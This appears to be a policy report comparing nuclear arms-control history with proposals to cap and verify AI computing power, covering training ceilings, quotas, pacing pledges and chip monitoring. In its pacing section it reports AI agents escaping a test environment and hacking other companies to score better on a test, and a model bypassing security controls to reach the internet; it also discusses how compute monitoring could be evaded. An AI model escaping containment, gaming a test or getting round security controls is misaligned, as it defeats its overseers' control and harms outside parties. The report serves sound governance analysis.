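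The treaty left many nuclear weapons unlimited. It counted each bomber as a single warhead, though an American B-52 can carry up to twenty nuclear cruise missiles. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that it didn't cover shorter-range nuclear weapons or some of Russia's newer, more unusual weapons. Russia has perhaps 1,500 warheads for shorter-range weapons, and the United States has about 200. China, which never signed, could build as many weapons as it liked.

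Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its participation the next year but promised to respect the limits. In the last full exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads and the United States 1,420. American officials later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for parts of 2024. A small excess would have made almost no military difference, and the United States had also stopped sharing its data, so Russia probably gained little from breaking the rules.

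In August 2026, NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, made the more general complaint that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the INF Treaty gives this some support. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile but stayed in the treaty until 2019, while Russia deployed the missile.

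Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. American and Russian stockpiles are much smaller than in the 1980s, but the end of the Cold War would have reduced them to some extent anyway.

### Since the limits expired

The United States and Russia had already used the only extension New START allowed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, but six months after the expiry the two sides still weren't talking about one (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Lewis and Stein mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for the first six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's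 spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

Either country could expand quickly by putting more warheads on the missiles it already has. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that this would roughly double both deployed arsenals. A Russian diplomat claims the United States has confirmed that it is ready to do this and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*, Russian state media). Both countries can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspections neither can easily tell how many warheads are on each missile.

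Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

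A treaty among China, Russia and the United States would have to settle again what share of warheads each may hold. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Limits based on present stockpiles would hold China to about an eighth of either rival's total. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the Cold War superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance, and China has reason to suspect that a new treaty would serve the same purpose. Trump said before the summit that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if it halted its own expansion, which he called "a hard thing." If a future treaty bases its limits on the stockpiles of the day, China will get a larger share by building more warheads before it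 signs, much as fishermen built up their catch records before quotas arrived.

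## What limits on AI computing power have been tried or proposed?

Battleships and missile silos suited treaties because a rival could count them from outside. AI models are much harder to count because a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and the methods for building it spread through papers and staff who change jobs. The closest equivalent to a silo in AI is compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems, because it comes from physical chips.

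Few companies can make the best chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and identified the companies that own 15.7 million of them.

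AI companies share the time everybody has to prepare for dangerous systems. A company that builds such a system early shortens that time for everyone, including the companies that held back. Chips aren't a common-pool resource, since a rival can't take a company's chips by working faster. Limits on compute are meant to protect preparation time by restricting an input, as limits on boats are meant to protect fish. Both kinds of limit become less effective as better methods get more out of each chip or boat.

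### Ceilings on the size of a training run

Companies create an AI model in a training run, which may use thousands of chips for weeks or months. They measure the run's size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a reference point, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but may reach only about 40% of that in training. At that lower rate, a thousand H100s need about a month to do 10²⁴ FLOP.

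Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set ceilings. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The other three come from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

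| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Ban on clusters faster than | Licence or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

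The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the lowest ceiling but only a 250th of the highest. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce something dangerous, and they think guessing too high would be far worse than guessing too low. Their agreement would let people keep using existing models but limit further training of those models to 10²³ FLOP, since otherwise a company could keep improving a model it already had.

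A ceiling on the computing power used in each training run would narrow but not close the gap between developers. If the ceiling were 10²⁴ FLOP, a company with 1,000 H100s would reach it in a month, while one with 100,000 would reach it in seven hours. The larger company couldn't build a bigger model, but it could train a hundred models in the same month and keep the best one. It would also have far more chips left for serving customers.

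The effect of a ceiling on computing power depends on who accepts it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. In either case, whoever ignored the limit would take the lead. Even a global agreement would change competitors' shares, because those below the ceiling could catch up with those at it. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up America's lead.

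### Limits on the speed of a cluster

An inspector enforcing a ceiling on training runs has to know what the chips are doing, but a limit on the speed of a cluster, a group of chips wired together, applies whatever its owner runs on it. That speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s).

Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would allow a cluster of about 10,000 H100s. Running at full speed, that cluster would take more than three years to do the 10²⁷ FLOP they allow for a single run, so in practice their speed limit is stricter than their limit on total computation. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and a cluster running at that limit could do 10²⁷ FLOP in under four months.

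Scher and colleagues propose a ban on keeping more than 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

None of these speed limits restricts how many clusters one company may own. A company with ten clusters at the limit can run ten times as many experiments as a company with one. A rule meant to change companies' shares of computing power would have to add up all the clusters each one owns, which again raises the problem of false names.

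### Quotas for countries

The United States came closest to dividing compute by quota in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion set no quota for 18 allies and kept the near-ban on chip sales to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Most other countries each got a quota for 2025 to 2027 equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips. India and Switzerland had the same quota, although India has about 160 times as many people.

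Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year didn't count toward the quota, and a government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies could also get around the quota by obtaining a separate authorization, which had its own limits. An American company with this authorization had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of allies.

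These percentages protected America's share of the world's compute but let the total grow as fast as factories could make chips. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Because the quotas never had a real trial, we can learn more from them about the politics of dividing compute by country than about its effects.

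In January 2026 the department began to consider sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which it had previously refused by default. One condition was that a company's shipments of a chip to China, measured by processing power, could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. China could therefore get at most a third of what the two countries bought of that chip. Unlike Japan, which had agreed to its ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty, China never agreed to this limit. The rule didn't count chips made in China, and it allowed more sales to China as American purchases grew.

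### The call for pacing

Until 2026, most demands for a slowdown came from outside the leading AI companies. That changed after 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. He later said companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

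A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI systems of a given capability are developed. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and it had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

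In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress now. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a swarm of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones, but he now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

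His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government help because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, whatever their motive.

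Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed within hours, and suspects that the real purpose is to protect the leading companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. President Trump pushed back, and the White House didn't want to lose America's edge over China. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists Trump's opposition, the profit motive, and competition at home and abroad among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

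Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. Such a limit would reduce the danger without changing who leads. But the comparison leaves out how much negotiators fought over the ratios in those treaties, and a country that is behind may not want a limit that keeps it there.

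At the end of November, Amodei proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and control the pace of frontier development. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone.

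That gap shows how much a company can lose by holding back alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. The day before his announcement, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI improving itself, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

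Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave up any chips. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

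### What the law requires now

All of these delays are voluntary, and no American law caps the compute a company may use for training. Some laws use compute thresholds, but only to decide which companies have extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers of models above the same threshold must publish safety frameworks. In the European Union, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP normally counts as a systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce its dangers.

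The strongest binding controls in the United States apply to exports. In 2026 the Trump administration used them on finished models as well as chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Each decision affected one company and did not limit its compute, so the company could keep training its next model while customers waited for the current one.

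Amodei wants Congress to tighten the controls on chips. He supports three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These controls are meant to preserve a lead over China, but they don't slow the companies that hold that lead.

### Limits on how a company uses its chips

In November the policy writer Anton Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. The most detailed answers have come from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit. Its staff would let companies keep their chips but limit the share used for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful.

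*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that each company use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. Auditors may struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety portion. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would then be giving the improvements to its rivals.

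Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned this into an audited cap. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, which chips it used and how long it took. The company would then classify each job, counting any that made AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. An outside auditor would check the totals. In a longer version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies publish the results every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps thirty projects chosen at random from those they had not classified as capabilities research.

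In one example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and 19% in serving customers. After a reallocation, capabilities research gets 19% and serving customers gets 51%. The chips still earn money, unlike a boat that stays in port, so companies can accept the limit more easily. But they can also use that money to buy more chips.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very quickly, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something stronger. Nobody can test the estimate in advance, because it depends on how fast AI would otherwise have improved.

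Other limits restrict which models a company can use in its research, rather than the number of chips. Under one of Lifland and colleagues' August proposals, companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a wait of 14 days by about two weeks. By his estimate, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. He stresses that the uncertainty is large, but if he is even roughly right, the postponement gives everyone else very little extra time, even though it could cut Anthropic's lead in half.

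Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. This design is the most likely to favour careful developers, because a company with better safeguards could go ahead while a reckless one waited. Lifland prefers compute caps for now. He and his colleagues had called limits on risk the best system in principle, but warned that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse such subjective judgments. Choosing a number is also hard. Their example limit was less than 1% existential risk per company per month, but one company that stayed just under it for a year would create a risk of about 11%.

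### Who would get the first quotas?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and none of the policy types they list is a per-company compute quota. But any cap on compute implies some way of dividing it. For example, a ruthless company might have 600,000 chips and use 60% of them for capabilities research, while a careful one has 400,000 and uses 30%. The table compares the 15% cap with several ways of dividing a fixed total of 150,000 research chips.

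| Rule | Ruthless company | Careful company | Ruthless company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 360,000 | 120,000 | 75% |
| 15% of each company's chips | 90,000 | 60,000 | 60% |
| Fixed total, divided by past research | 112,500 | 37,500 | 75% |
| Fixed total, divided by chips owned | 90,000 | 60,000 | 60% |
| Fixed total, divided equally | 75,000 | 75,000 | 50% |

The 15% cap helps the careful company because it stops the ruthless one from putting a larger fraction of its chips into the race. But it has the same result as setting quotas in proportion to chips owned, so it rewards whoever bought the most. It also doesn't fix the total number of chips used for research, so if the ruthless company bought another 400,000 chips, it could use 150,000 for research and its share would rise to 71%. Fixed quotas would prevent this, though a company might still buy chips in the hope of getting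 a larger quota when the government next revised them.

Quotas based on past research would be worse, since the ruthless company would keep its 75%. Companies have had reason to expect a limit since at least July 2026, so a government using past records would need ones from before that date. But old records quickly become unfair in such a fast-growing industry, and they would shut out companies founded since.

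It also isn't obvious who should hold the quotas. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If quotas went to chip owners, developers would have to lease the right to do research from companies that sometimes compete with them, much as Icelandic fishermen without quota had to lease it from boat owners. If quotas went to developers, a cloud company could own a million chips and have no right to train a model on them.

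As with fish, an auction would favour whoever could pay the most, and equal quotas would work only if the authority counted each company and its subsidiaries as one.

### Compute for public researchers

Governments have also tried to give compute to people who couldn't buy it. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot in 2024 that lends academic researchers time on government and donated computers. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced chips, in 2025. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a similar public cluster for California.

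These programs are small. Isambard-AI has about one in 3,700 of the advanced AI chips in Epoch's count. The programs also add to the total supply of computing power instead of reserving part of it, so they don't change the competition between companies. Lifland and colleagues would set aside 25% for published safety research. This would be a true reserved share and vastly larger, although the companies would still choose the projects.

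If a cap made compute scarce, universities could rarely outbid AI companies for it. They would probably need to be given a share, as Alaska's Bering Sea villages were.

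## Could a limit on AI computing power be checked and kept effective?

If nobody can check a compute limit, a company that secretly exceeds it gains an advantage over every company that obeys. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three jobs: sending all new chips to monitored sites, finding the chips people already own, and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden. They expect directing new chips to monitored sites and controlling their use to stay feasible even under very low limits, but not finding existing chips. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal obstacles or how governments would respond to a violation.

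### Tracking new chips and finding old ones

New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the building where it will run. If this tracking failed, governments could stop production.

Today's export controls and sales records are much weaker than this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 100,000 H100s. This is only about half a per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, but a single cluster of that size could reach a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

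Chips that report their location are still at the research stage. A chip can show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect such chips to need better protection against tampering than current chips have.

A check of the chips already in use could start with Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI couldn't link 4.5 million chips to a particular company. About 1.1 million of those are in Chinese hands, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI has confirmed sites for only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

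Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. In the one study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, detection worked well for sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but was unreliable for smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a determined government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

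Satellites could help a great deal in enforcing the highest of the proposed ceilings, 10²⁷ FLOP, but rather little in enforcing the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would need almost eight years to reach the highest ceiling and about three days to reach the lowest.

Starting early would also make the search easier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If this continues, the chips sold over the next year will have about one and a half times the computing power of all those sold before. A tracking system that began now would cover most of the world's compute within a year, while one that began a year from now would have to find all those chips after they were sold.

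### Inside the data centre

Inspectors could start work at once if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count a site's chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Inspectors would learn how many chips the site has and whether they have power, but little about what the chips are computing.

If governments agreed to stop training tomorrow, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. A shutdown is easy to confirm, but customers would lose the models they already use. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen.

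These tools would have to confirm fairly specific claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples: that certain chips only run models and don't train them, that the model they run has passed agreed tests, and that a training run uses agreed code and data.

A working draft called *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to do this without handing secrets to a rival:

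1. Simple devices on the network cables record the data that pass between the chips.
2. The owner keeps the records and gives the inspector only a hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random.
4. The owner puts the matching records into a sealed computer, which repeats or examines the work and reports only whether it followed the rules.

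Random checks work well against frequent cheating. If 1% of the records show a violation and the inspector picks 300 at random, the chance of picking at least one that shows a violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one record in 10,000 shows a violation, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding one, and the inspector would need about 30,000 checks to reach 95%.

A record can also fail a check because of an ordinary fault. If an honest owner's records fail once in 10,000 checks, an inspector who makes 30,000 will find about three failures. Under the draft, both sides would therefore test the system beforehand and agree on how to investigate a failed check. The draft also relies on somebody guarding the equipment, since no known seal or sensor is sure to stop a capable government from tampering with it.

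Scher and Thiergart also like a cruder method, which limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside it and a slow one to everything else. The slow connection would be fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but none of the company's code. The method should be possible with small changes to existing technology.

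Most of the other methods were years from use when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, and they are still in trials. In mid-2026 Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was using one rack of Nvidia H200s to build a pilot system that checks work by repeating it. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such systems and publishes the results, including the failures. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in 2025 that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but the current trials are too small to count as one.

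Governments may refuse inspections even when the technology for checking works. Coe and Vaynman's point about weapons inspections applies here too, because an inspector who can see what a data centre is computing may learn military or commercial secrets. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes computing resources as moderately transparent, because outsiders can see data centres and their power supplies. But an AI treaty could cover commercial data centres and not military ones, just as the 1963 test ban left out underground tests.

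### Whistleblowers, spies and auditors

People inside a secret project can reveal things that cameras and satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work, partly because both methods have a long record in other fields and can test almost any claim. But nobody can count on a whistleblower coming forward in time. The West learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, 14 years after the ban on such weapons took effect. Small projects also employ fewer people who might talk.

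Companies could report how they use their chips, but a company under a research cap would have an incentive to underreport, like a skipper reporting his own catch, because any use it hides lets it do more. Even an honest company would find some claims hard to support. According to the United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), developers themselves find many properties of their most advanced models difficult to verify directly.

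*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor has to establish both that the chips it can see are doing what the company reports and that the company has no other chips. Lifland argues that almost every way of pacing AI needs both checks, even a rule that delays the use of a new model, because a company could break any such rule on unmonitored chips.

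Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project think their basic method, in which the company logs and classifies its computing jobs and an auditor reviews them, would fail against a company trying hard to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Nobody has yet carried out such an audit, and Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

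A 6% error matters a good deal under a tight cap. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap on capabilities research could use 21% without being caught, 40% more than allowed. Take the two companies from the last section, a ruthless one with 600,000 chips and a careful one with 400,000. If only the ruthless company cheats, its share of the research compute rises from 60% to 68%. Under a 5% cap, the same error would let it use 11% of its compute for research, more than double its limit.

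Auditors also need money and independence. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. She also describes the inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI services that the inquiry used. An auditor who depends on the company under investigation may find it hard to be tough on that company next time, though the payment doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

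### How quickly a ceiling loses its effect

Even a perfectly enforced limit becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms and data let developers build an equally capable model with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. It resembles the improvement in fishing gear but is far faster. The compute needed for a given AI capability has been halving in well under a year.

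Nobody knows exactly how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that it halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year.

Several newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall in required compute at several times a year, possibly ten times or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared older models with newer ones that matched them using less compute. It found falls of between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but calls this method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60-fold figure by giving some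 capability levels more weight than others. The median in the same data is about 16-fold.

The important question for a ceiling is how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing capability, and the studies that measure this directly tend to give the higher figures. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable working estimate, although the evidence for it is thin. The table shows what a fixed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow, measured by the compute needed today to get the same result.

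| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to halve | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 × 10³² |

If the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, the strictest proposed ceiling will in three years allow systems as capable as the loosest ceilings allow today. If it falls threefold a year, this will take a little over six years.

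The five-year figures also show the risk of extending these trends too far. If all 20.2 million advanced chips were H100s, they would take nearly five months to do 10²⁹ FLOP and about 3,000 years to do 7.8 × 10³². Nobody has evidence about how efficient algorithms could become at that scale.

A ceiling might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Some methods give large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. They were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better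 balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Over the same period, the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. If a ceiling stopped that growth, developers would gain less from such methods.

This is a good reason to doubt that a ceiling would erode tenfold a year for long. But it doesn't apply to methods that already work below the ceiling, and a company could still find more of them by running thousands of small experiments.

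### Many small clusters, longer thinking and downloaded models

A ceiling on training runs rests on the assumption that a dangerous model needs a large cluster that inspectors can watch. Distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work on one model over ordinary networks, weakens this assumption. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small sites. AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing better methods for distributed training.

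Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training, by training it further or letting it work longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a separate, lower ceiling on further training. Letting a model work longer is harder to limit because it looks like ordinary use, and it is getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year.

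A ceiling on computing power cannot undo the release of a model that anyone can download. If the best downloadable models are three months behind the best closed ones, a closed model that alarms governments in January would have a downloadable equal by about April. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which a downloadable model, GLM 5.3, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A ceiling could prevent the next such model, but people who have copies of GLM 5.3 would keep them.

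### The closing window

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) argues from these trends that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI at all. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, but his argument is also meant for governments that don't. They may want the option later, and he argues that they will lose it unless they act to keep it.

Training a leading AI model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments can therefore watch the few places able to train such a model far more easily than the many able to run it. Once a dangerous model exists, they would have to watch every place that could run it. Deleting the model wouldn't settle the matter, because the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy remains.

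Barnett lists 15 developments that could take the option away and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and longer running; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can keep itself running |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; changes in world politics |
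| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; states that refuse inspection; weak enforcement |

Some of these problems make others worse. Better algorithms, for example, are more of a problem if many chips are already untracked. Barnett also argues that governments may not recognize a point of no return until they have passed it, since nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He therefore advises them to act early.

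The argument is most convincing about chips, because each year of delay adds more compute than all the years before it. It is weaker when it relies on his definition of a catastrophically dangerous model, which includes any model that could substantially help build a more dangerous one. Amodei wrote in September that AI was already speeding up its own development. By that definition, some catastrophically dangerous models may already exist, in which case preventing their training would no longer be enough.

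The lack of a clear warning sign is a good reason to take precautions that impose little burden, but it can't by itself justify very burdensome ones. Most of Barnett's recommendations would impose little burden. Governments would track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and start talks with rivals.

One of his proposals would make the limit easier to check but would also give the largest owners a bigger share of the compute. He would limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and have them rent from large cloud companies instead, since a few big data centres are easier to watch. Universities and small companies would then depend on suppliers that sometimes compete with them, much as New Zealand's independent fishers depend on the companies that own quota.

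### Falling ceilings and limits on research

The simplest response to better algorithms is to keep lowering the limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²³ after one year and 10²² after two. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could do 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters that fit in a small room, and far more people could break the rule.

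Falling ceilings also protect whoever built a large model first. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so a company that had trained one above the ceiling could go on selling it, while a newcomer could never train an equal one. This is another case of grandfathering, but it is better justified than usual because banning the old models would take useful services away from everyone.

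Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Officials might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the most capable models, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention.

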